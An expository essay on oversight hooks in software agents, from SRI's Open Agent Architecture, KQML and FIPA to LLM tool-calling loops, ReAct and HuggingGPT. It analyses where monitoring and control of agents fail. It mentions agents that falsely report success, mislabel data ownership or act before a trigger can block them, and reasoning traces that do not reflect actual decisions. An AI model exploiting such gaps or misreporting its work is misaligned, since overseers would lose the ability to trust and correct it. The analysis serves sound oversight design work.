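# Oversight in facilitator and belief-desire-intention agents, and its loss and recovery in LLM tool use

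## Oversight hooks and the two ways of choosing tools

A software agent is a program that chooses and takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. Research on agents goes back at least to the 1980s. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that an agent was expected to have in the classic literature: it works without step-by-step direction, responds to changes around it, takes the initiative, and communicates with other agents. Most newer agents are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes such an agent as a model, some tools (outside functions the agent can use, such as a calendar search or a mail program) and written instructions.

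A person who uses an agent delegates a task and some of the choices about how to do it. For example, a manager who asks an agent to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved leaves open whether to write or phone, how to word the message, and whether to check that the colleague has seen it. The agent may then delegate to the mail program or to another agent. With each handover, there are more choices that the manager cannot see unless the software exposes them.

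Older agents stored their options, and often the rules for choosing among them, as data that another program could read. In most LLM agents, a single model reads descriptions of the tools and writes the next action, so much of the choosing happens inside that model.

### Seven hooks

An oversight hook is a point where a person or program other than the deciding component can read a decision, or change it before it takes effect. Programmers also use "hook" in a narrower sense. In Anthropic's *Hooks guide* for its coding agent, Claude Code, a hook is mainly a user-written command that runs at a set moment, whatever the LLM would have chosen. Such a command is one way to build an oversight hook. Other ways include an approval button and a list of goals that an operator can edit.

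Between a request and its result there are seven points where a designer can put one. The manager's message about the meeting illustrates each.

1. Capability declaration, an agent's or tool's published statement of what it can do. The mail program's entry reads "sends messages to company addresses", and an administrator can delete it.
2. A request in a form a program can read. The agent fills in separate fields for recipient and message, so a filter can check that the recipient works for the company.
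3. The routing choice, meaning which tool or agent gets the request. A routing table lists mail, chat and text message as candidates and marks the one that the program picked.
4. The choice of plan or subgoals. The manager can see that the agent will look up the colleague's calendar before it writes, and can strike out that step.
5. A record of what the agent is committed to. Until the colleague confirms, a stored entry keeps the agent trying to reach her, and deleting the entry ends the attempt.
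6. Permission, refusal and interruption. The manager gets the draft before it goes out and can approve it, reject it or stop the agent altogether.
7. A trace of who did what. The log for that morning shows that the manager made the request, the agent wrote the text and the mail program sent it.

A system can have some of these without the others. A complete trace cannot stop a message that has already gone out, and an approval button is of little use to a manager who cannot see what the agent will do next. It also matters whether the information shown to the manager is what drives the agent. Editing a stored list of commitments changes what the agent does if the program works directly from that list, but may change nothing if the list is only a note about those commitments.

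### Explicit and implicit orchestration

Orchestration means deciding which tools or agents do which parts of a task, and in what order. It is explicit when a fixed program decides using readable data. For the meeting message, the program could use a table of contact methods and a rule to send a text message if the colleague's calendar shows her travelling, and mail otherwise. Orchestration is implicit when an LLM decides while generating text. The LLM receives descriptions of the same three methods and chooses one by writing its name.

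Bădică and colleagues make much the same distinction. In the older "agents and artifacts" design, the agent's surroundings consist of programmable objects with known operations, and the agent selects a prewritten plan that invokes one of those operations. An LLM agent infers from an ordinary-language description that it needs a tool, and composes the call on the spot. They call the older interface "formal and explicit" and the newer one "semantic and implicit", and judge the newer one more flexible but less predictable and harder to verify.

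An overseer can rerun the contact rule on the same calendar and get the same answer, or work out what it would have picked had the colleague been at her desk. Editing one line of the rule changes every later choice in a known way. An overseer can rerun an LLM too, but the same prompt may produce a different response, and nobody can predict how much rewording a tool description will shift its choices. Reruns give useful evidence about the LLM's behaviour, but they don't reveal the rule behind it.

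Explicit orchestration could handle only the cases its developers had written rules for. The expert systems of the 1980s kept their knowledge as hand-written if-then rules, and their developers could trace a conclusion back step by step. Bădică and colleagues describe how these systems failed on any question outside their rules, and how slowly people could add new rules. The contact table has the same weakness. If the manager adds "but break it to her gently, she has moved her holiday for this", no row applies. An LLM will at least produce something sensible, which is a large part of why developers accept the loss of predictability.

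Developers still build both ways. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system a "workflow" if code fixes its path in advance and an "agent" if the LLM directs its own process and tool use. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended ones, but warns that agents require some trust in the model's decisions. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of work at the company Imprint, describes a partial retreat from LLM-driven workflows. The engineer first expected an LLM with tools to handle arbitrarily complex workflows, and still thinks this is possible, but found that some problems were far simpler, cheaper and faster to solve with ordinary software.

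Many systems mix the two, so the distinction applies better to single decisions than to whole programs. In what Anthropic calls routing, an LLM or a conventional classifier sorts incoming requests into categories, and code sends each category to its own next step. When an LLM does the sorting, its judgement is implicit, but its output is a label that the code handles as data, and a reader of the code can list every possible destination. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) reports that production systems increasingly let an LLM break a task into parts while fixed rules constrain what the tools may do.

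### The tool-calling loop

An LLM by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a host, which is the application that runs it, passes it tool descriptions and executes its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request written by the LLM. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual cycle.

The host first sends the model its instructions, the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies its arguments. If the model calls a tool, its response contains a block with the tool's name and named arguments, along with a marker indicating why generation stopped. The host reads the block, runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either calls another tool or finishes. The host never sends the model the tool's code.

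LLM applications and tools exchange short, readable messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting the two, and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives a weather service as its example. The tool's declaration consists of the name "get_weather", a one-line description and a required text field for the location. The call repeats the name and fills in "New York", and the result is a short text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies. Programs of the 1990s could easily have handled such messages, but the step between declaration and call has changed. The protocol's designers intend tools to be "model-controlled", meaning that the LLM finds and invokes them based on its understanding of the context.

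Because the host executes the call, it can check the call first. Alenezi gives generic pseudocode for this check. The loop runs for up to a fixed number of steps. At each step, it assembles a context from the current state, the agent's memory and a set of policies, which are rules kept outside the agent on what it may, must or must not do. The LLM proposes a next step. The loop tests the proposal against the policies, repairs it if it fails, and only then runs the tool, in a sandbox to limit damage. The pseudocode does not retest the repaired step, but a cautious implementer would probably add that test. Claude Code implements a similar check. According to Anthropic's documentation, nearly every tool call triggers an event, and a handler outside the model receives the call's details, inspects them and can return a decision.

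This checkpoint depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search on its own servers, and several searches may take place before the application receives a response. The response includes blocks that show what ran and what it returned, but by then it is usually too late for the developer to refuse an individual call. There are exceptions. For instance, if the model calls one of the developer's own tools at the same time, control returns to the application before the server tool runs.

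So the list of available tools, the call, its arguments and its result stay visible, but the alternatives the model weighed and the reason for its choice do not. After the meeting message has gone out, the log contains a call to the mail tool, the colleague's address, the text and a confirmation. It doesn't show whether the model seriously considered chat, or whether a stray phrase in the mail tool's description determined the choice. Some influences are not in the conversation at all. For common operations such as running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes tool schemas on which it has already trained Claude, over thousands of successful runs. The tool list doesn't show this training, or that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents.

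Of the seven hooks, the bare loop supplies a capability declaration and a readable request, and it gives the host a natural place to check permission and record a trace. It shows the result of the routing choice but not how the model made it. A plan or a record of commitments exists outside the model only if a developer asks for one.

### How the choice moved into the model

Expert systems date from earlier decades but boomed in the 1980s. Over the 1970s and 1980s, researchers also worked on distributed AI, in which several programs divide a problem among themselves. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store their beliefs, goals and adopted plans as separate data, came out of the study of practical reasoning. In the 1990s, facilitators held other agents' declared abilities and routed requests to them, and researchers standardised the messages that agents exchange, first with the language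 KQML and then through the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996. In the 2000s, researchers worked on the Semantic Web, an attempt to annotate web pages so that programs could reason over them. Work on LLMs then produced the prompting method ReAct in 2022, the HuggingGPT system in March 2023, OpenAI's function calling that June, MCP in November 2024 and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2025) sums up the three decades as a migration in which the work of establishing what things mean moved from the agent platform to the data, and then into the model.

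Engineers built most of the old hooks for integration and reliability, not for supervising an AI they did not trust. FIPA's standards let agents from different makers negotiate and coordinate. Programs used capability declarations to decide where to send work, and developers used traces of fired rules to find the faulty one. Oversight was largely a by-product, since people could read the data because other programs had to. This limits what one can expect of the old designs, because a format that lets programs understand each other does not by itself expose a program that deceives.

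*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to make some of the reasoning visible again. An agent at step *t* ordinarily picks its next action from a set *A*, given a context *c<sub>t</sub>*, the sequence of its observations and actions so far. *ReAct* enlarged that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L*, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation, but it joins the context and so can influence later actions. The team prompted Google's PaLM-540B model with a few worked examples that mixed thoughts, actions and observations. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, 27.4% of the model's answers matched exactly, against 25.7% with the thoughts removed. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, ReAct beat earlier trained systems by 34 percentage points.

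Yao and colleagues also claimed that people could read ReAct's thoughts to learn the basis of a decision, and edit them to correct the agent midway. If so, ReAct would supply the hook on plans that the bare loop lacks. But among the correct HotpotQA answers that they examined by hand, 6% came with invented facts or reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raised a larger doubt. It traced the method's success on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task at hand, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the particular content of the thoughts. Even using synonyms in the examples could upset performance. That result concerns how well prompted models did, not whether their thoughts reflected their actual reasoning, and it predates models that developers train to reason at length.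 Still, if the content of the thoughts did not make the agent succeed, it was weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) exposed rather more. It used ChatGPT to direct specialised AI models from Hugging Face, a public repository. ChatGPT first turned the user's request into a list of tasks, each with an identifier, its arguments and the identifiers of the tasks it depended on. If the user asked for a picture of a girl reading a book in the same pose as an existing image, ChatGPT was meant to list pose detection as task 0 and image generation as task 1, dependent on task 0. For each task, ordinary code then selected the models of the right type, ranked them by number of downloads and passed the top few to ChatGPT with their descriptions. ChatGPT picked one and gave a reason. The system then ran the chosen models, and ChatGPT wrote up the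 results.

Here the plan existed as data before anything ran, so a program could have checked it or a person could have changed it. The routing choice was half explicit, because anyone could recompute the shortlist from the download counts. The stated reason could not have guided the choice, because the prescribed format put the chosen model's identifier before the reason, and an LLM writes from left to right. Shen and colleagues wanted the structured list because later stages of their pipeline had to parse it, much as the agents of the 1990s had to parse one another's messages.

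## The Open Agent Architecture: a facilitator that routes requests

The research institute SRI International developed the Open Agent Architecture (OAA) in the 1990s. This framework let people build applications out of agents whose programmers had not planned for them to work together. An office application might combine a calendar, a mail program, an employee database and a speech recogniser, all on different machines and in different programming languages. Martin, Cheyer and Moran (1999), in *The Open Agent Architecture*, describe the framework's central component, the facilitator, as a broker. It matches each request with the agents' declared abilities and passes the request on itself, whereas a matchmaker would only tell the requester which agents could help.

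SRI International's *Open Agent Architecture (OAA) Developer's Guide* describes version 2.0 of the software, in which an ordinary agent connects to a facilitator at startup and registers its services. The agent then normally sends its requests to the facilitator and receives other agents' requests from it. The messages are in the Interagent Communication Language (ICL), an extension of the logic programming language Prolog. In what SRI calls "transparent delegation", a requester describes what it needs and the facilitator finds agents to do it, so the requester's programmer need not know which agents exist or where they run.

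Users could also type or speak English. Cheyer and Martin's (2004) patent on OAA, *Unified messaging methods and systems for communication and cooperation among distributed agents*, follows the question "What is my schedule?" through an office system. The facilitator first sends the sentence to a natural-language agent, which translates it into ICL. That agent sends requests about the words it cannot resolve, and in response the user interface supplies the user's name and the calendar agent supplies the meaning of "schedule". The facilitator then routes the ICL version to the calendar agent. The system therefore interpreted the language before choosing an agent to do the work, and a misreading would usually show up in the ICL request, where another program could catch it.

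### Solvables and unification

OAA's term for a capability declaration is a "solvable". It has three parts: a goal template, a list of parameters and a list of permissions. The guide gives this one for a simple mail agent:

`solvable(send(mail, ToPerson, Msg), [callback(send_mail)], [])`

The goal template, `send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)`, describes the service. In Prolog notation, capitalized names are variables, so `ToPerson` and `Msg` can vary, but `mail` is fixed. The single parameter names the procedure in the agent's code that handles the request. The permissions list is empty, so the defaults apply, and these let any other agent call a service of this kind.

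The facilitator finds suitable agents by unification, a form of pattern matching in which two expressions match if filling in the blanks in either or both can make them identical. The request `send(mail, 'Adam Cheyer', 'OAA meeting at 3:00')` unifies with the template above when `ToPerson` is filled in with Cheyer's name and `Msg` with the text. A request that begins `send(fax, ...)` does not, because "fax" and "mail" differ and neither is a blank. The requester can leave blanks too. In Cheyer and Martin's example, "Remind Bob about lunch" becomes a request with a blank for the message type, so fax, phone, mail and pager agents can all match it.

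This makes the routing choice reproducible. Anyone with the list of registered templates can work out which agents a request will match. A program can also check without sending the request, by calling the facilitator's built-in service `can_solve`, which takes a goal and returns the addresses of the agents whose templates match. SRI International's *Open Agent Architecture (OAA) Agent Library Reference Manual* shows an example query that returns agents 10 and 12. An overseer could call `can_solve` before every sensitive request.

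Unification compares symbols without regard to their meaning. The template does not show which blanks the requester must fill and which the agent will fill in its reply, so a programmer has to work that out from context or code comments. If one developer writes `send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)` and another puts the message before the recipient, their requests still match, but the message and recipient are swapped. Cheyer and Martin relied on shared vocabularies to prevent this.

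A solvable can also include a test, which the facilitator evaluates before it sends a request. For example, a natural-language agent that handles only English can declare a test on the request's language, and the facilitator then withholds requests marked as Spanish. This is close to a policy check because a program other than the agent applies the rule. But the agent's developer writes the rule, so it does more to filter out unsuitable requests than to protect others from the agent's actions.

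### Compound goals and advice from meta-agents

One request can contain several goals, which ICL joins with Prolog's operators for "and", "or" and "if ... then". Cheyer and Martin translate "Fax it to Bill Smith's manager" as:

`manager('Bill Smith', M), fax(it, M, [])`

The comma means "and". The variable `M` appears in both goals, so the name that answers the first goal becomes the recipient in the second. The facilitator works out the subgoals, selects agents for each, sends the requests in a workable order and collects the replies. If the original goal is still incomplete, it plans again.

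The facilitator also has to decide what may run in parallel. If three databases list managers, querying all three does no harm and may find an answer that one of them lacks, but sending the second goal to three fax agents would give the manager three faxes. The request in the patent has a single setting, `strategy(action)`, under which the facilitator sends the question about the manager to every suitable agent but avoids duplicating the fax.

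A compound goal is a small, readable plan. Before any fax goes out, a program can check the goal and determine that the system will look up a manager and send that person a document. However, the plan is visible only if the requester writes it as a compound goal. An agent can instead accept a simple goal, work out the steps in its own code and send one request at a time. Earlier versions of OAA gave developers little choice but to work this way, because they accepted only flat lists of goals that ran in parallel.

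The facilitator's rules are general and contain nothing about faxes or managers. Specialised advice comes from meta-agents, which are ordinary agents that declare a solvable called "meta". According to SRI's guide, when no connected agent can handle a request, a "lookup" meta-agent may start several agents that can, and a "prioritize" meta-agent may then improve the order in which the facilitator tries them. If several meta-agents could advise on the same point, the facilitator consults them one at a time until one returns something useful. If none does, it uses its defaults.

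Meta-agents gave an overseer a good place to intervene, because adding one could change how a whole system routed its requests without changing the facilitator or the other agents. They could also make explicit routing implicit, because SRI allowed them to use learning algorithms or neural networks as well as rules and user preferences. If a meta-agent used a neural network, an observer could still read the order it recommended but could no longer derive that order from a rule.

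### Following one notification

The guide's main worked example is a message about a meeting. An agent sends the facilitator the goal `notify('Adam Cheyer', 'OAA meeting at 3:00')`, with the parameter `context(message_request_114)`. The requester does not specify mail or telephone. The request then sets off a series of others:

1. The facilitator matches the goal with a notification agent, whose job is to reach people by the most appropriate means.
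2. The notification agent needs to know where Cheyer is. It sends a request for his whereabouts, which goes to the calendar agent.
3. It needs a way to reach him there, so a further request goes to a database agent for his phone number or email address.
4. It chooses a medium. For email, it requests `send(mail, 'Adam Cheyer', 'OAA meeting at 3:00')`, and the mail agent does the rest. For a phone call, it first has a text-to-speech agent turn the message into audio, and the phone agent then plays the audio down the line.

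Each of these later requests carries `context(message_request_114)`. The agent library, shared code included in every OAA agent, copies the label from each request to any requests that result from it, whichever agent makes them. When the mail agent's procedure runs, its parameters contain the label and a `from` entry that identifies the immediate sender. The `from` entry alone would show only that the notification agent requested the mail. With the label, an auditor can trace the mail to the original request and separate the calendar and database lookups for this message from those agents' other work that day. An agent further down the chain can add its own label without removing the earlier ones.

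The library can't always copy the label automatically. OAA lets an agent postpone its reply to a request that takes a long time, such as moving a robot across a room, and do other things in the meantime. If the agent sends further requests during that time, the library can't match them to a job, so the programmer has to attach the label with a separate call. If the programmer forgets, those requests can't be traced back to the job. Requesters also choose their own labels, and the guide doesn't restrict the choice, so two requesters could choose the same one.

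In *Multimodal User Interfaces in the Open Agent Architecture*, Moran, Cheyer and colleagues (1997) describe how one of them used the system to find his new home in a tight rental market. He told it, in English, to notify him immediately when a house in Menlo Park came up for less than 1,800 dollars, and an agent had three online newspapers scanned at regular intervals. To illustrate what happens after a match, Moran and colleagues suppose that he is in a meeting. The notification agent looks up the conference room in his calendar and finds that the room has only a telephone. The phone agent then dials the room, asks for him, checks a password that he enters on the keypad and plays the advertisement.

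The messages in such a run record what each agent requested and received, but neither they nor the facilitator's records would show why the notification agent preferred the phone to a pager. According to Cheyer and Martin, the agent applies rules about when to use each medium, together with the user's preferences, so a person with access to its code and data could reconstruct the reason.

### Controls on a request

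Several parameters let the requester steer or limit what the facilitator does. The most direct is `address`, which bypasses the matching and sends the request to a named agent, making the routing entirely predictable. But SRI advised programmers against naming specific agents, so that the facilitator could use better ones as they joined.

If a request has no address, the facilitator sends it to every matching agent in parallel and gathers all their answers. The manual calls this the "query" strategy. It suits questions but can be a bad default for requests with side effects. The guide's notification example sets no strategy, so in an office with two notification agents, both would get the request and Cheyer might be told about his meeting twice. The "action" strategy avoids this by trying one agent at a time and stopping at the first success. But if the first agent delivers the message and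 wrongly reports failure, the facilitator will still try the second.

The default also weakens privacy. Any connected agent can get a copy of every mail request sent under the query strategy, including the message text, just by declaring, with the template `send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)`, that it can send mail.

Two numerical limits do less than their names suggest:

- `solution_limit(N)` caps the number of answers from each agent, and caps the total only loosely. Suppose a requester wants at most ten answers and has the facilitator try agents one at a time. If the first two of four candidates return twelve between them, the facilitator leaves the other two alone, but the requester still has twelve. If the agents work in parallel, each of the four may return up to ten.
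- `time_limit(N)` makes the request fail if no answer arrives within N seconds. It does not necessarily stop the work. The guide warns that an agent may still return answers after the limit has passed, and presumably an agent that was about to send a mail may still send it. An operator who took the timeout as a cancellation and tried another route could cause a duplicate.

After a request finishes, `get_address` returns the list of agents that received it, and `get_satisfiers` returns those that produced at least one answer. Agents that appear only on the first list either failed or had no answer. For a compound goal, each list covers all the subgoals together, so it does not show which agent handled which part. The lists also leave out any agents that the recipients contacted through their own requests. For the meeting message, `get_address` would return the notification agent but not the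 calendar, database or mail agents it contacted. To see the full chain, an auditor has to collect the messages and sort them by context label.

### Triggers and data ownership

One way to collect those messages is with a trigger, a stored instruction to act when a condition holds. A communication trigger reacts to messages that an agent sends or receives, and a data trigger reacts when someone adds, removes or replaces a stored fact. Other triggers respond to the clock or to events that a particular agent can detect, such as new mail. An agent can install triggers on itself, on the facilitator or on another agent. To follow the meeting message, an auditor could install a communication trigger on the facilitator that tests each message for `message_request_114` and forwards any match to a logging agent.

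Such a trigger would observe the message but probably not block it. According to the manual, an agent's main loop reads an incoming message, executes it, and only then checks whether it should set off a trigger, so a trigger on a forbidden request would fire after the agent had acted on it.

Triggers also gave OAA a limited record of what its agents had committed to doing. Cheyer and Martin suggest that an installed trigger can be seen as the agent's commitment to carry out the action whenever the condition holds. The library stores triggers as data, so another program can list an agent's triggers with an ordinary query and remove one with a standard call. Removing a trigger ends the commitment because the library works directly from the stored entry. In the rental example, deleting one trigger would have ended the search.

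The stored entry specifies the action but not which agent will perform it. When a trigger fires, its action typically goes to the facilitator as a new request, and the facilitator chooses among the agents connected at that moment. Someone who approved "when mail arrives about security, notify me" on Monday approved whatever notification agent might be running on Friday. Cheyer and Martin present this as an advantage, and it is one for integration, because old triggers can use a new fax agent without any change to existing code. However, an overseer cannot predict the result from the trigger alone.

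By default, OAA's library also records which agent created each shared fact and when the fact was last modified. A factory's scheduling agent, for instance, can tell which agent submitted each job, and the library can automatically delete an agent's jobs when that agent goes offline. Other agents can query the facts that belong to a given owner.

These records are useful for tracing honest mistakes but much weaker against an agent that lies. According to the manual, an agent adding a fact may specify the owner, and the library enters the real originator only if the agent leaves that field blank. Data that clients store on the facilitator is automatically writable by other agents, so they may also alter or delete it. Version 2.0 also gave agents no way to refuse a trigger, so the mechanism that lets an auditor watch an agent would let any other program do the same.

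### What the facilitator could not check

SRI built OAA for agents that cooperate, and the way it chose among them depended on their developers' honesty. Each solvable can include a utility, a number from 0 to 10 in the guide (1 to 10 in the manual) that indicates how well the agent performs the service. The default is 5. When several agents match, the facilitator sends the request to those with higher numbers first, and under the action strategy the top agent may be the only one to receive it. The developer picks the number and nothing in the scheme tests it, so a bad mail agent rated 10 gets the request before a good one whose developer left the default. HuggingGPT's ranking by number of downloads was crude, but it drew on other people's choices. In OAA, a meta-agent with better information could correct the order if someone had written one.

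The permissions were no stricter. SRI's guide describes them as "extremely simple, and limited" and promises a more comprehensive scheme later. The three permissions control whether other agents can call a service, read data or write data, and each applies to all agents alike. A mail agent could not use them to accept requests from the calendar agent but refuse those from a visitor's program. Its developer could get the same effect by having the handling procedure check the `from` entry, but then the rule would be inside the agent, where the facilitator and other programs could not read it. Cheyer and Martin's patent does describe permissions for selected agents, but patents can cover things that have not been built, and the version 2.0 guide doesn't mention such permissions.

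A larger limit is that OAA does not check how an agent works internally. SRI wanted developers to be able to "wrap" existing programs, so it required only that an agent accept requests and return replies in the right form. A mail agent reports success by returning the completed goal, `send(mail, 'Adam', ...)`. An agent that discarded the message could return the same goal, and `get_satisfiers` would list it among the successes. To detect this, someone would need evidence from outside the exchange, such as the mail server's log or a call to Adam.

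OAA let agents communicate directly, without going through the facilitator, although Moran and colleagues made little use of this. They describe one application, CommandTalk, that connected a spoken interface to a simulator. The simulator's components exchanged so many messages that the designers gave them a separate channel and presented the whole simulator to the facilitator as a single agent. The facilitator could record the commands sent to the simulator and the results it returned, but not the messages between its components.

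Moran and colleagues call the facilitator "a potential bottleneck" at high volumes, and Cheyer and Martin add that if a lone facilitator fails, the system can stop. One remedy was to connect several facilitators in a tree, each passing on requests that its own agents could not handle. The patent describes another, which splits the facilitator in two. A planner, with copies in several places, turns a goal into an explicit plan that names the agents for each part. The planner gives the plan to the requester, and the agents then carry it out among themselves.

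With that split, the complete plan would have existed as data before anything ran, which is better for an overseer than the ordinary design. But no central program would have monitored whether the agents followed the plan, so an overseer would have had to collect messages from every agent instead of from one facilitator. The facilitator's central position made OAA easy to watch but also limited its size. That limit mattered little for the office assistants and map interfaces SRI was building, which had fairly light traffic.

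The evidence that OAA worked comes mostly from demonstrations. Before one demonstration of CommandTalk, the computer broke down, and its replacement had no microphone. The team added a telephone agent from another project, and it automatically became the source of speech. This is good evidence that facilitators made agents easy to recombine. It does not show how often operators noticed a bad routing choice in time to stop it, which SRI did not set out to test.

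### OAA on the seven hooks

OAA generally made decisions easier for an outsider to read than to change.

| Hook | Could an outsider read it? | Could an outsider change it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability declaration | Yes, by querying the facilitator | Barely. The standard calls let an agent withdraw its own declarations, not a peer's |
| Readable request | Yes, if it was in ICL and went through the facilitator | Partly, through a test that the receiving agent declared |
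| Routing choice | Yes, before the request with `can_solve` and afterwards with `get_address` | Yes, with an address, a strategy or a meta-agent |
| Plan or subgoals | Only if the requester wrote a compound goal | Only by changing the goal before sending it |
| Record of commitments | Only those stored as triggers | Yes, by removing the trigger |
| Permission, refusal and interruption | Permissions, yes; refusals inside an agent's code, no | Partly. An operator could shut an agent down, but permissions treated all agents alike |
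| Trace of who did what | Yes, if someone collected the messages and the labels were intact | Not applicable |

Routing scores highest because an outsider could predict the facilitator's choice, change it, and confirm it afterwards. In the bare tool-calling loop of an LLM agent, an outsider can do only the last of these with any confidence.

OAA was weakest on permission and interruption. An operator could stop an agent with a halt message or with the "Kill" command in Start-It, SRI's program for launching and monitoring agents. Both stopped the whole agent, so halting the mail agent to prevent one message would also stop everyone else's mail. OAA had no standard step in which the facilitator held a single request until a person approved it. Each agent's developer would have had to decide to add one, though this would have been fairly easy because OAA treated the user as another member of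 the community of agents, and an agent could send a question to a person much as it queried a database.

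## KQML and FIPA: advertising what an agent can do

In OAA, an agent normally relied on the facilitator to find a recipient and pass the request on. KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language) and the later FIPA specifications split that service into separate acts, each with its own name in the message, so an agent could ask which agent to contact without also having its request forwarded. KQML came out of a US defence research programme on sharing knowledge bases, and its developers began experimenting with it in 1990. Both standards cover the messages between agents but not how the agents work internally.

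### A label on every message

A KQML message wraps its content in a label and a few fields. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, give this query about the price of a share in IBM:

```
(ask-one
  :content (PRICE IBM ?price)
  :receiver stock-server
  :language LPROLOG
  :ontology NYSE-TICKS)
```

The first word is the performative, which names the kind of act the sender performs. Here it is `ask-one`, used to request a single answer. The content is the question, with `?price` marking the unknown value. The last two fields give the language of the content and its ontology, a shared vocabulary in which "PRICE" has an agreed meaning. With `ask-all` in place of `ask-one`, the sender would get every answer in one reply, and with `monitor` it would get a new message whenever the price changed. KQML reserves about two dozen performatives, including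 `tell` for assertions and `achieve` for asking another agent to bring something about.

Because the label is separate from the content, a program can sort messages without understanding them. In the system Finin and colleagues built, each agent has a router, a small program that handles everything the agent sends and receives but never reads the content. An overseer could likewise use the labels to hold every `achieve` message addressed to a mail server and let questions through.

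Such a filter would depend on how developers used the labels. KQML lets a community of agents add its own performatives, so the overseer's list could be incomplete. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, reported in 1998 that KQML agents were notorious for sending nearly everything as some variant of `tell`. In those systems, a filter on labels could have done little to distinguish one message from another.

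### Recommend, recruit and broker

An agent declares its abilities with the performative `advertise`. A KQML advertisement contains a template for a whole message, including its performative, whereas an OAA solvable contains a template for a goal. The stock server might advertise that it accepts `monitor` messages about the price of any share. A server that advertised only `ask-one` for the same subject would offer single answers without updates.

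Suppose that agent A wants to know whether X is true, agent B has advertised that it takes such questions, and a facilitator holds the advertisement. If A already knows about B, it can write to B directly. Otherwise it can wrap its question in one of three performatives and send it to the facilitator:

- `recommend`: the facilitator replies with B's name, and A contacts B itself.
- `recruit`: the facilitator forwards the question to B, and B answers A directly.
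- `broker`: the facilitator forwards the question to B, receives the answer and passes it to A.

The difference is small for a single question, but Finin and colleagues point out that it matters more for a subscription. If A uses `broker` to subscribe to IBM's share price, the facilitator relays every change during the subscription. If A uses `recruit`, the facilitator handles only the opening request. If A uses `recommend`, the facilitator learns what kind of question A wants to ask, but has no record of whether A then asks it or what else A asks B later.

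A's programmer decides which of these to use. KQML doesn't require `broker` or block direct messages, so an organisation that wanted its facilitator to monitor all traffic would have to impose both rules itself. When a program looked up facts that had been declared remote, one early Prolog interface intercepted the lookup, queried a remote agent and returned the answer as if it came from the local database. The declaration was the only sign of this delegation in the program's code, though the exchange would still have been visible in the network messages.

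As with OAA, the evidence that KQML worked comes from prototypes. One linked a military transport planner with a scheduler, a knowledge base and a tool that reasoned from past cases, none of which had been designed to work together. In another, which ran across three sites, one agent loosened any query that returned nothing and tried again, a second chose databases and divided the query among them, and others translated the results. An observer who collected the messages could probably have noticed when the databases received a looser query than the user had submitted.

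### Matchmakers and brokers compared

A facilitator acts as a matchmaker when it answers `recommend` and as a broker when it answers `broker`. *Middle-Agents for the Internet* (Sycara, Decker and Williamson, 1997) treats both as "middle agents", which connect agents that need a service with agents that provide one. It classifies middle agents by who initially knows the requester's preferences and who initially knows the provider's capabilities. Another type is the blackboard, where requesters post what they want and providers look for requests they can handle.

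| Middle agent | Who knows what the requester wants? | Who knows what the provider can do? |
|---|---|---|
| Matchmaker | The requester | Provider, matchmaker and requester |
| Blackboard | Requester, blackboard and provider | The provider |
| Broker | Requester and broker | Provider and broker |

A company looking for a supplier can search a matchmaker's list without telling the matchmaker how much it is willing to pay. If it uses a broker instead, it has to reveal more to the broker, but the supplier need not learn who the customer is.

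Sycara and colleagues ran initial experiments comparing matchmaking with brokering on load balancing, robustness, privacy and the handling of changes in preferences or capabilities. They conclude that brokered systems are more vulnerable to certain failures but adapt faster when the available agents change rapidly. The structure of the two systems helps explain this. If a broker crashes, requests stop, whereas agents that a matchmaker has already introduced can continue without it. But a broker can redirect work as soon as a provider withdraws, while a requester relying on an old introduction may find out only when its next request fails. A broker can also spread work evenly because it assigns all the jobs, whereas requesters choosing separately from the same list may all pick the same provider.

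The same structure determines what an overseer can do. A broker handles each request, so it can log, delay or refuse any of them, whereas a matchmaker is no longer involved once it has introduced the agents. An administrator who discovers a faulty mail agent can delete it from the matchmaker's list, but agents that already have its address may go on sending it mail. A broker could cut it off from all of them at once, but anyone who breaks into the broker can read everybody's requests.

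### FIPA's directory and its Agent Management System

FIPA divided the administrative work between two agents. Its *Agent Management Specification* (FIPA, 2001) requires both on every platform (the machines and support software on which a group of agents runs). The Directory Facilitator lists services, like the yellow pages. The Agent Management System lists the agents themselves and controls whether they run.

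FIPA's example directory entry, for an agent called CameraProxy1, gives the agent's address, a service of type `description-delivery`, an ontology for traffic surveillance and some properties, including the identifier `camera1`. To search, an agent sends a partly completed entry, and the directory returns the entries that contain all the values it filled in. A search for `description-delivery` from `camera1` would return CameraProxy1 and any other agent with the same two values. Anyone with a copy of the directory can reproduce the search, as with unification in OAA. However, the Directory Facilitator is a matchmaker despite its name, so the searcher picks from the results and doesn't have to record why.

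An agent may refuse to perform a service it has registered, and FIPA's request protocol includes a `refuse` message for this purpose. A refusal is useful to an overseer because it is explicit, whereas in OAA an agent that produced no answer might have failed, declined or found nothing.

Each FIPA platform has exactly one Agent Management System, and an agent must register with it to get a valid identifier. The management system can create, suspend, resume and terminate agents. An agent can ignore "quit", a request to shut down, but not "destroy", which only the management system can initiate. Either the agent or the management system can begin a suspension, but only the management system can end one. While an agent is suspended, the platform stores its messages or forwards them to another address.

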